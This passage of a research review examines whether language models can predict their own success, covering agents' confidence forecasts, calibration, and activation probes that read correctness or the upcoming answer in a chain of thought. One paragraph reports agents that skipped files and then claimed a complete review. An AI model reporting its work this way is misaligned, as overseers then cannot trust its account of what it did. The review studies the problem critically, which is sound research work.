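The search for bugs reduced the calibration error in all three models, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one case, a patch was meant to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier. The ordinary reviewer saw a tidy one-line change and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs found that a later function would drop the identifier and gave the patch a 25% chance, and it did fail. The search cost $0.52 per task and the ordinary review $0.23.

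A prompt that lowers a model's confidence in every patch will also reduce calibration error when most attempts fail. Kaddour and colleagues therefore measured how far confidence fell on good and bad patches separately. For GPT, it fell by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, so the search for faults added no information. For Claude, it fell by 8 and 16 points, and for Gemini by 5 and 18. Those two models apparently found some real faults, but the difference between good and bad patches was not statistically significant for either.

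For GPT, a statistical correction worked better than the new prompt. The researchers fitted a curve that converts stated probabilities into observed success rates, which reduced the calibration error to 0.01. The correction needs records of past results, and it doesn't change how the forecasts rank the patches. Since the AUROC is 0.58, the corrected forecasts would mostly lie near 35% and would do little to help someone decide which patches to distrust.

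Combining the forecasts from before and after the task involved a similar trade-off. Taking the lower of the two reduced GPT's calibration error to 0.32. Taking the higher one best separated GPT's successes from its failures, with an AUROC of 0.68, but raised its overconfidence to 44 points.

### Why halfway forecasts fail and final ones can succeed

Forecasts made at the end of a task are much better for web research than for programming. In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five open-weight models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, answered hard questions by searching the web and stated their confidence at every step. The average AUROC was 0.85 at the last step. Halfway through, none of the measures tested exceeded 0.60, including several based on token probabilities.

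They attribute this to agents often abandoning one line of search for another. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find, 87% of runs contained at least one such switch. An agent's confidence before a switch refers to a search it later gives up. Before the last switch, the correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 in every combination of model and benchmark. Five steps after the switch, it was between 0.3 and 0.5. The pattern held among questions of similar difficulty.

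A programmer also tries approaches and drops them, so switching may explain why forecasts in the middle of a programming task are poor. It can't explain why the ordinary review of a finished patch ranked so badly. A likely reason is that an agent can check the answer to a search question against each of the question's conditions, while a patch can look right and still fail a test the reviewer has never seen.

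### Models tested later in 2026

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, also asked models to forecast their success before their first action. They tested GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, and two small models with 9 billion parameters, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, on command-line tasks such as repairing software or configuring a service. Each model tried every task 32 times, which gives a much better estimate of its true chance of success than a single run. Single runs can be very misleading. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents five times with the same settings on scientific tasks, and in 42% of cases some runs finished and others did not.

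All three models were overconfident. On the easier of two benchmarks, the average forecast exceeded the actual success rate by 13 points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax and 38 for Qwen. On the harder one, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. Suvarna and colleagues conclude that small models are worse at anticipating success. But most of the difference in overconfidence comes from how often the models succeed. On the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2 solved 73% of attempts and Qwen 42%, so their average forecasts must have been about 86% and 80%. Qwen's success rate was therefore 31 points lower than GLM-5.2's, while its average forecast was only about 6 points lower. On one task, both models predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

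A stronger model can therefore appear well calibrated until it is given tasks that are hard for it. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, report an example from mathematics. In August 2026, they asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and to give a probability for each. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model predicted an average success rate of 61.7%. It solved nine problems, or 10.3%, and computer-checked proofs confirmed these results.

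The model's AUROC of 0.714 was higher than that of any single forecast in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance of success, and five of the other 70. The ranking result rests on few independent successes, since two of the nine solved problems were linked, as were another three. The overconfidence is partly due to selection, because the model chose problems it thought it could solve, which favours those whose difficulty it had underestimated. Still, its average forecast was six times the actual success rate, and that error is too large for its probabilities to guide decisions about which problems are worth attempting.

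Models released late in 2026 also still fail programming tasks often enough for forecasts to matter. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 60 tasks written by senior engineers, each built around a point where a leading model had failed. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of its attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 46.1%. These rates are close to the break-even point of the $1 contracts, where a model gains most from knowing which half of them to decline.

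Newer models are also unreliable when they review work after the task. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports how often three models accepted failed patches by 35 programming agents on SWE-bench Verified. For the median agent, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of the failed patches, and Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each accepted about 66%. All three models rejected failed patches more often when many other agents had solved the same issue. The models were judging other agents' work, so this does not test self-knowledge, but it suggests that part of the difficulty is recognising bad code, whoever wrote it.

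Agents' reports can also be wrong about simpler matters than whether a patch works, such as whether they have read every file. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to review every file in a set. The agents left some files unread in 67.9% of runs. In four-fifths of those runs, they claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files.

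### Training on the eventual outcome

Prompts and experience in context reduce overconfidence without reliably improving the ranking. Wiedmann and colleagues found that agents were better calibrated when they received more information about the task, such as which specialised software to use and how. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried training instead. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, which played text games and shopped on a simulated website. At every step, it chose an action and stated its confidence c that the whole attempt would succeed. With Y = 1 for eventual success and 0 for failure, the basic reward for the forecast was

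1 − (c − Y)².

If an agent's true chance of success is p and it states a chance of c, its average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)². This is highest when c = p, so exaggerating or hedging lowers the agent's average reward.

When Hathidara trained the agent on recorded attempts, its AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85, depending on the environment. Much of that may reflect simple clues, because a predictor that used only the step number and output length reached 0.79 to 0.86. An attempt still running after many steps, for example, is probably failing.

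Training during live play in one of the games allowed a stricter test. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Over the first three steps, when the step number does not help prediction, the AUROC rose by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the reward, compared with 0.02 when training rewarded only the correct format. The trained agent could recognise tasks it was likely to fail from its first step, but it was much less able to tell which of several attempts at the same task would succeed.

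Part of the remaining problem may be that models have trouble putting their forecasts into words. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) reports that an agent's activations were a far more reliable signal of its success than the text it produced.

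## Reading coming success or failure from a model's activations

A probe can estimate a model's chance of success from its activations, without asking the model anything. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell whether a reasoning model's intermediate answers are correct. A long chain of thought usually contains several such answers, because the model checks its result or tries another method, and researchers can mark each one right or wrong.

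### From a chain of thought to a probe

The procedure has five steps.

1. The model solves up to 1,000 training problems from one dataset, and the researchers split each chain of thought into paragraphs.
2. They begin a new chunk wherever a paragraph contains an expression such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check", which suggests a new line of reasoning.
3. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracts the answer that each chunk reaches and compares it with the correct one. The researchers merge any chunk without an answer into the nearest chunk that has one.
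4. They record the activations of the model's last layer at the last token of each chunk.
5. They train a small network to turn these activations into a probability that the chunk's answer is right. Often a linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the activations, worked well enough.

Zhang and colleagues tested six models on three sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, MATH and the harder AIME competition) and one set of logic puzzles. They report AUROCs above 0.7 throughout, although their table gives 0.67 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on logic. The probe for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model exceeded 0.9 on AIME, but that test had only 104 answers, from 25 problems. The probes were well calibrated, with an error of 0.10 or less in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset and 0.14 in the worst. The researchers also used a probe to stop the reasoning early, which cut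 token use by up to 24%.

Most of these probes judge an answer the model has already written, so they check rather than forecast. In a separate test that came closer to forecasting, researchers used the Llama model's activations at the end of each paragraph to predict whether its next answer on MATH would be right. Accuracy peaked at 79%. It was about 65% a tenth of the way through the chunk of reasoning that led to the answer, 69% halfway through, and 74% when 95% of the chunk was complete.

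Those accuracies are less impressive than they look, because most of the answers were right. About 77% were right in the training data, and about 70% in the test data, judging by the precision and recall that Zhang and colleagues report for their main probe. Always predicting "right" would have been about as accurate as the probe was halfway through a chunk, and more accurate than it was at the 10% mark. This comparison slightly disadvantages the probe, because its training gave extra weight to the rarer wrong answers. AUROC, on which a constant prediction scores no better than chance, also rose as the answer came closer.

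Probes trained on mathematics transferred poorly to logic. In the Llama model, a probe trained on GSM8K reached an AUROC of 0.56 on the logic puzzles, and one trained on MATH reached 0.63. Even a probe trained on logic reached only 0.67, so the poor transfer is partly because success on these puzzles is hard to read from the activations. In the other five models, probes trained on mathematics scored between 0.60 and 0.76 on logic.

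Ranking transferred from easy to hard mathematics better than calibration did. The Llama probes trained on GSM8K and MATH had AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.76 on AIME, but calibration errors of 0.25 and 0.28. More than 70% of the answers in their training data were right, compared with about 35% in the AIME training data, which probably led the probes to overestimate the chance that an AIME answer was right.

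Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was not trained to reason at length. This probe was much worse at ranking answers and less well calibrated, and they suggest that training on long chains of thought strengthens the information about correctness. But the comparison favoured the reasoning model, whose probe had about six times as many training examples because each response contained several answers. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) later reached an AUROC of 0.95 on complete solutions by Qwen2.5-3B, which is also not a reasoning model.

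### Predictions before and just after the start

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) predicted a model's success before it had written anything. They used the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B at the last token of the prompt, on three sets of mathematics problems. They balanced each set so that the model solved exactly half the problems and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

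Their probes were right on 60% to 76.4% of the problems. For comparison, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018 suited to classifying text, to make the same prediction from the words of the prompt, and it was right on 53.5% to 69.1%. The probes did better on every set of problems, but only by 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points, so most of what they could predict could also be predicted from the wording of the question. A stronger text classifier than BERT might have narrowed the gap.

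Probing later in the reasoning did not always improve accuracy. On olympiad problems, the Llama probe was right 76.4% of the time before the first token and 75.9% after the last. On multiple-choice algebra, the Mistral probe improved from 64.7% to 80.2%, but BERT also improved, to 71.8%. In its failed solutions, Mistral often wrote that the answer options contained a mistake, which a text classifier can detect.

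David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, tested whether a model's activations during reasoning predict its success. He gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning mode on, 750 easy and 750 hard MATH problems and trained linear probes on the activations after 4, 8, 16 and more tokens. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.84 after only four tokens. David concludes that a model's "internal self-assessment of success" tends to emerge that early.

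His own figures suggest that problem difficulty explains much of this. Qwen solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a forecast based only on whether a problem was easy or hard would have an AUROC of about 0.77. Within the two groups, the probe's AUROC after four tokens was 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones. The probe was therefore using more than the easy or hard label, but it could still be detecting difficulty, which also varies within each group.

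David shows that the probe's performance declined at later positions because the sample changed, not because the signal faded as the model reasoned. Short solutions to easy problems had already ended, so hard questions were over-represented among the remaining long chains. Only 566 of the 1,500 solutions reached 512 tokens. Within each difficulty group, accuracy stayed nearly constant.

The 512-token mark was also the maximum length of a solution, which is very short for a reasoning model. Many of the failures may be solutions that ran out of tokens. If so, the probe partly predicts whether a problem needs a long solution. Afzal and colleagues used the same limit, but with models that write shorter solutions.

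### Difficulty and self-assessment

Researchers train a probe on labelled answers, and it will use anything in the activations that correlates with success. It may have learned that the model usually fails at problems of this type, in which case it is detecting difficulty. A probe that detected the model's self-assessment would use information about the particular attempt, such as a sign that the last step did not work out. Either kind of probe can help someone choose which problems to send to a stronger model, but choosing which of ten solutions to the same problem to trust requires information about the attempts, because the difficulty is the same for all ten.

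Four comparisons help distinguish the two interpretations or show whether the model has privileged access to what the probe finds. The three early papers include few of them.

| Comparison | Question it answers | Zhang and colleagues | Afzal and colleagues | David |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict from the question alone | Is difficulty enough? | No | Yes, with BERT | No, but separate results for easy and hard problems |
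| Predict from the written reasoning | Is the wording enough? | No | Yes, with BERT | Only its length and the spread of next-token probabilities |
| Compare attempts at the same problem | Does the probe read the attempt? | No | No | No |
| Read another model's activations | Does the model have privileged access? | No | No | No |

The third comparison matters most, because pooling different problems can give a high AUROC to a score that doesn't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same problem. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the first question are right, and all ten get a score of 1. One answer to the second is right, and all ten get a score of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty answers but 0.5 within each question.

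Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses this as a formula:

AUROC_pooled = λ × AUROC_within + (1 − λ) × AUROC_between,

where λ is the share of success–failure pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. In the example there are 100 pairs and 18 of them share a question, so λ is 0.18. With one attempt per problem, as in the experiments by David and by Afzal and colleagues, λ is zero. However high the AUROC, it then measures only how well the probe ranks different problems.

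### Several attempts at the same problem

Bulut repeated David's test on public data with 256 attempts at each of 128 MATH problems by the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. After four tokens, the AUROC pooled across all problems was 0.849, almost the same as David's. Bulut then scored the same probe within each of the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures. The average AUROC was 0.496, with a 95% interval of 0.466 to 0.527, and it stayed at chance at all ten positions up to token 512.

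Predictions based on problem difficulty alone can score as high as published probes. Bulut predicted whether each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions would succeed using only the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem, and got an AUROC of 0.873.

Bulut's results only partly match David's. Bulut's pooled AUROC fell to 0.59 by token 16, while David's stayed around 0.8 for much of the first 100 tokens. The two experiments used different models, and David's had a much tighter length limit, so David's model, Qwen3-8B, may have carried information that Bulut's lacked. However, David's experiment cannot show whether that information was about the attempt itself.

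Bulut also found that activations carry a little information about whether an individual attempt will succeed. A new probe, trained after subtracting each problem's average activations, reached a within-problem AUROC of 0.556 at token 32. Separate probes for each of the 22 problems did very well on three of them. In two of those three, failed attempts were only a sixth to a quarter as long as successful ones, because the model sometimes answered almost without reasoning. The probes could detect from the first tokens when it was doing so.

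Yuan and colleagues made a similar comparison on finished solutions, using five attempts at each of 50 problems. In three of four ordinary models, the probe gave wrong attempts clearly higher error scores than right attempts at the same problem, and in the fourth the difference was slight. In the one reasoning model they tested, right attempts had higher error scores, but the difference was not significant and only 14 problems had both right and wrong attempts.

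This advantage was of little practical use in their selection test, where the probe chose the most promising of 12 attempts at each problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, its choice was right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 70%, 72% and 75%. A probe can therefore have an AUROC of 0.95 across problems and still be almost unable to choose between solutions to the same problem.

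The same paper compares the model's activations with its words. Qwen2.5-3B expressed an average confidence of 4.87 out of 5 in right solutions and 4.55 in wrong ones. After the first step of the reasoning, the probe had an AUROC of 0.79, while a simple classifier that read the text of that step had 0.59. Yuan and colleagues call the gap "concealment". But the activations also carry information about the question that may be missing from the text of the first step, so the question's difficulty could explain the gap without any concealment.

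The experiments gave little evidence that the models depend on the signal the probe detects. Shifting the activations away from the probe's "error" direction during generation raised accuracy by at most four points, and the strongest shift lowered it by six points in the smaller model.

Bulut predicts, but has not tested, that the AUROCs of Zhang and colleagues' probes would also shrink considerably if right and wrong answers were compared only within the same problem. These probes may hold up better than the early readings because they judge answers the model has just reached, and a single chain of thought can contain both right and wrong answers to one problem. Zhou and colleagues found support for this distinction in five reasoning models, using token probabilities instead of activations. Information about the question's difficulty was available early in the response, while information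 that separated right from wrong answers to the same question was weaker and lay mostly near the end.

### Difficult for whom?

A probe that detects difficulty can still be useful, and it may detect how hard a problem is for that particular model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used competition problems with results from school students and success rates for several models. Probes trained on activations from before the first output token could predict both. For the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, the probe predicted the model's failures better than the students' results did, so it had learned more than what people find hard.

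Longer reasoning made these forecasts worse. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high, its success rate on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the AUROC of a linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The AUROC of a classifier using only the question's text also fell, from 0.68 to 0.58. A non-linear probe reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information was still there in a form the linear probe could not use. The linear probe's AUROC could also have fallen because longer reasoning lets the model solve problems that are predictably hard for a quick attempt, leaving failures that depend more on chance.

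Reading "the model's own difficulty" from its activations need not involve privileged access, because language models often fail on the same problems. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, predicting one model's success from another model's activations at the end of the question. On mathematics, the other models' activations predicted success about as well as the model's own.

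This could have happened because the models succeeded on the same questions, as they did about three-quarters of the time in mathematics. A probe that predicts Gemma's success would then predict Llama's too. Ashuach and colleagues therefore also scored the probes only on questions where one model succeeded and the other failed. On factual questions, the model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5%. The researchers attribute this to each model remembering different facts, which other models' activations cannot reveal. The model's own activations still had no advantage on mathematics, so the test found no sign of privileged access before mathematical reasoning starts.

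### What probes read at the end of the reasoning

Probes detect more in a finished chain of thought than the problem's difficulty. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, sorted the failures of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, both in thinking mode, by restarting the model many times from different points in each failed chain. Some problems were beyond the model from the start, since almost no continuation succeeded. In other chains, the model could still succeed until a particular step, after which it almost never did. In the rest, it could still have succeeded from every point tested.

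Their probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used eleven simple features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checked its work, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The researchers had decided in advance to count only a lead of at least 0.05 as evidence that the probe used information in the activations, and the probe's lead was smaller than that for both models.

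The probe missed more failures when the problem was beyond the model than when the model could still have succeeded, the reverse of what would be expected from a probe that read only difficulty. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it rated a wrong answer as at least 50% likely to be right in 47% of the cases where the model could still have succeeded. It did so in 81% of the cases where one step had ruined the attempt, and in about the same share of those where the problem was beyond the model. A second probe, trained on the success rates of the restarts, gave lower scores to the ruined attempts than to the recoverable ones, so the activations contained information about the ruined attempts that the first probe did not use in this way.

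These misses may occur because the first probe follows the model's own judgement of its answer, which may be favourable when the model has settled on a mistake. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tested for this in four ordinary models with up to 14 billion parameters. Lu took one right and one wrong answer to each question, to keep difficulty equal, and read the activations at the end of each answer. A separate prompt asked the model to judge whether the answer was correct.

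The informative cases are right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. A measure of correctness should score the right answers higher. Lu computed the average difference in activations between right and wrong answers in one subject, mathematics or films, and used it to score answers in the other. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the endorsed wrong answers tended to score higher.

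Lu kept only cases where the model was fairly sure of its judgement, so the experiment does not show how common such conflicts are. None of the models had reasoned at length, either. Still, the experiment is the best evidence here that a probe can detect self-assessment. It also counts against using the word "know", since the probes' predictions tended to match the model's judgement when it was wrong about its own answer.

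## Reading the coming answer from a model's activations

A probe can predict which answer the model will give, right or wrong, rather than whether the model will succeed. If it can do this early in a chain of thought, the model may have already chosen its answer, so that the rest of the chain adds nothing, or the answer may just be easy to predict. Three experiments from 2026 got different results on how early a probe can predict the answer, and the latest raised doubts about what such a probe detects.

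### Comparing activations with the written reasoning

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Both answered four-option multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall of facts in 57 subjects. GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to answer.

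After each paragraph of reasoning, the researchers tried to name the model's final answer in three ways. First, an attention probe took a learned weighted average of the activations at all the tokens so far and turned it into a probability for each option. Second, they made the model answer immediately. Third, a monitor (a separate model, here Gemini 2.5 Flash) read the unfinished chain and named the answer the text had settled on, or replied "N/A" if there was none yet.

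Probes had to average over many tokens to predict the answer well. Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work, reports mean accuracy on MMLU across the whole reasoning chain in its summary, *Reasoning Theater*. The best attention probe reached 87.98%, while probes that read a single token never exceeded 31.85%, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, long before the monitor was. On GPQA, all three methods began near chance and improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues calculated how fast each method's accuracy rose along the chain and averaged the difference between the slopes. For example, if the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 70% to 95% while the monitor's rises from 25% to 95%, the slopes are 0.25 and 0.70 per chain, so the gap is 0.45. If both rise at the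 same rate, the gap is zero.

| Model | Questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A monitor that stayed 40 points behind the probe throughout would also have a gap of zero, so the gap has to be read alongside the accuracies. The contrast between easy and hard questions is also much clearer for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS, whose gap on GPQA was more than half its gap on MMLU.

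One MMLU question was about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe gave option B a probability above 90% before the reasoning began, and that probability did not change. DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call this "performative" reasoning. Goodfire explains that the word describes a mismatch between the text and the model's apparent internal state, and does not imply deception.

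On a question about the output of a Python program, the probe at first favoured option B, which would have been right in an older version of the language. Its confidence rose to 90% as the model examined the options. At step 38, the model noticed the difference between the versions and switched to option C, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. Boppana and colleagues give this as an example of genuine reasoning. It also shows that a probe can be highly confident in an answer that the model then abandons.

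Signs of rethinking in the text were somewhat more common when the probe was less confident. In 215 of 522 MMLU chains from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. In those chains, 2.0% of steps contained a reconsideration, a sudden realisation or a return to an earlier point, compared with 4.5% in the others. But the researchers found no consistent order between these steps and shifts in the probe's prediction, so a single "wait" in the text is not a reliable sign that the model is changing its answer.

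The probe predicted answers to MMLU questions less accurately at the start of the chain of thought in smaller models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. In the smallest, which has 1.5 billion parameters, its accuracy began near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the chain. How early the probe can predict an answer therefore seems to depend on how hard the question is for that model.

These results don't show privileged access. An outside model that solved the easy questions itself would often name the same option as DeepSeek-R1 before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The researchers let the monitor reply "N/A" so that it would not solve the questions itself. The gap therefore measures how late the answer appears in the text, not how much better the activations predict it than an outside model could.

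### Tasks where the answer appears only at the end

A model's answer is easier to read early from its activations when the model can recall that answer from memory. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve more varied tasks, including commonsense questions, mathematics and logic puzzles. They trained small networks to use the activations at a single token to predict the final answer, the next few tokens and the total length of the reasoning. They studied Qwen3-32B in thinking mode and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the same tasks. The smaller model's reasoning was shorter and more regular, so they treated its results as an upper bound on planning.

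In the Parity task, the model sees a sequence of digits and has to say whether a particular digit occurs an even or odd number of times. It counts through the sequence in its chain of thought. The table shows the probability the probe assigned to the correct final answer as the count neared its end.

| Point in the chain | Qwen3-32B | Model trained on the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| After the third-last digit | 0.52 | 0.51 |
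| After the second-last digit | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| After the last digit | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The prompt contained all the digits needed for the answer, yet with one digit left to count, the probe still did no better than chance. The model had apparently not combined that digit with its running total, or had not done so in a form the probe could read. In a second task, Cycle, the model must determine whether two points in a network lie on the same loop. The probe could read the answer only after the model had traced a complete path or loop.

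On commonsense and MMLU questions, the probe's accuracy rose much earlier. But even its best early predictions were less accurate than the answers Qwen3-32B gave with thinking switched off. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal comes from a rough impression based on familiar patterns, not from a plan for the reasoning.

The choice of probe may partly explain the weak results. Xu and colleagues read one token at a time, and Boppana and colleagues found that single-token probes missed most of what an attention probe could detect. This matters less for Parity, because both models also did little better than chance when they had to answer directly, and that result doesn't depend on a probe.

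The activations also contained little information about the upcoming wording. For the model trained on the tasks, the probe's five best guesses included the right token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but accuracy fell for tokens further ahead. It fell more slowly on tasks such as Parity, where the reasoning repeats a regular pattern.

### Predicting how long the reasoning will be

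A model that plans its whole chain of thought should also contain information about the chain's length. On most tasks, Xu and colleagues could not train a probe to predict this length reliably from the first few tokens. They succeeded on Parity and on a task about finding the largest sum in a list, but in both tasks the model works through the input item by item. A longer input therefore produces a longer chain, and the probe only has to detect the input's length. On Cycle, the chain's length depends on the path between two points, and the predictions were poor.

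*On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a more positive result, mainly from Qwen models. A linear probe could predict the number of reasoning tokens from the activations at the question, and strengthening or weakening certain directions in the activations changed that number. This result and the less positive one could both be right if harder questions lead to longer chains. A probe that detected difficulty would then predict length well across a mix of easy and hard questions, but poorly among questions of the same type.

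Even a good forecast from the question could give only a typical length, because chance early in the chain of reasoning strongly affects how long it runs. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied three small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. On grade-school mathematics, chains that began with "Okay" or "Alright" were much longer than those that began with "To" or "First". The researchers took the first 200 tokens of long chains, replaced only the first token with "To", and let the models continue. The average number of remaining tokens fell from 1,461 to 419 in the smallest model and roughly halved in the other two. Accuracy fell by one to three percentage points.

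The other 199 tokens were the same, so the first token must have continued to influence the model directly. When Liu and colleagues blocked attention to the first token from a few later positions, the difference in length between chains starting with "First" and "Okay" shrank by 51–96%. A probe that reads only the question cannot determine which of these openings the software will sample.

### The next name or the final answer?

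A model that compares several candidates in its reasoning has to name them. Just before it writes "Ben", its activations must contain the information needed to produce that name, even if it is about to reject Ben. A probe that appears to detect the final answer might therefore be detecting only the next name the model will write.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated these possibilities. They gave Qwen3.5-4B and Llama 3.1 8B artificial puzzles with several candidate answers and no superficial clue to the right one. The models wrote out their reasoning as ordinary text, with any thinking mode off. Using only runs that ended correctly, the researchers took the activations just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, provided it had not yet named the right one. They trained one probe on these activations to predict the next candidate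 and another to predict the final answer.

For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe named the next candidate with an accuracy of 0.966, compared with 0.234 for guessing among the wrong candidates. It named the final answer with an accuracy of only 0.221, compared with 0.186 for guessing among all candidates. The advantage of the next candidate, after subtracting chance from each, is

(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70.

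Llama gave a similar result, with a difference of 0.575.

The final answer became readable from Qwen3.5-4B's activations just before the model wrote it. Accuracy was 0.182 sixteen tokens before the model first named the answer in its conclusion, 0.393 four tokens before, and 0.857 one token before. It fell to 0.389 two tokens after.

The probe might have missed an answer that was present earlier. To test the probe's sensitivity, Han and colleagues added a signal for the right answer to the activations. At one-tenth of full strength, the signal raised accuracy to 0.317, so the probe could detect a fairly weak signal of this kind. But the model could have represented its answer more weakly or in another form.

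Han and colleagues also took the activations from just before the model mentioned one candidate and inserted them just before it mentioned another in the same chain. The model then named the first candidate in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the inserted activations came from a random point. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when no activations were exchanged. The activations that determined the next name therefore had little visible effect on the final answer. Han and colleagues treat this experiment as exploratory because they designed it after an earlier attempt to steer the models had failed its checks.

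The result was the opposite for Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, on MMLU questions. This time, Han and colleagues turned thinking on, used an attention probe like that of Boppana and colleagues, and included every point in the reasoning where the next option mentioned differed from the final answer. At one of the two layers tested, the probes beat always guessing the most common letter by 0.628 for the final answer and by 0.230 for the next option. Even before the model had mentioned any option, they beat that baseline by 0.402 for the final answer.

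On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe's output still matched the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time. The probe was therefore not simply solving the questions. However, some of these readings were taken after the model had already written its answer.

Han and colleagues changed the model, the task, the probe and the positions at once, so they can't say which change reversed the result. They tried to test two models on both kinds of task under the same conditions, but the probes for the next candidate did not train reliably on the puzzles.

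The task could plausibly explain this result. Llama did no better than chance on the puzzles when it had to answer directly, whereas a model can often recall an MMLU answer at once. As with Parity, the puzzles therefore probably gave no early answer to find. So the puzzle result doesn't show that Boppana and colleagues had merely detected the next option, but it does mean that studies of early answers need to rule this out, especially when the reasoning discusses the options one by one.

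In a separate test on MMLU, a probe did not detect the final answer early in the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A quarter of the way through, the probe's accuracy was 0.294, compared with 0.267 for always guessing the most common letter. But the probe used only 64 tokens at a time, and Boppana and colleagues had also found that early answers were harder to read in small models.

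### Reasoning after the answer has settled

If the answer stops changing partway through the chain, the rest of the reasoning may be unnecessary even if nothing was readable at the start. Scalena and colleagues looked for this point by forcing an answer after every sentence. With p_i as the model's probability for its forced answer after sentence i, they calculated

Δ_i = p_i − p_(i−1)

and called the sentence with the largest rise the "commitment boundary". If the probability is 0.20 at the start and 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.92 after the first four sentences, the boundary is the third sentence.

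In GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to competition mathematics, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second-largest. That difference in size is the evidence that the model settles suddenly, since every chain has a largest rise by definition. The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 26B, a Google model, often reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, while GPT-OSS-20B reached it after 43–68%.

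The researchers tested whether the text on each side of the boundary mattered by changing numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to harder competition problems. In one condition, they cut the chain at the boundary and changed numbers before it. In the other, they kept the whole chain and changed only numbers after it. In both, they then forced the model to answer and checked whether the answer had changed.

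| Numbers changed | Same answer, changes before the boundary | Same answer, changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

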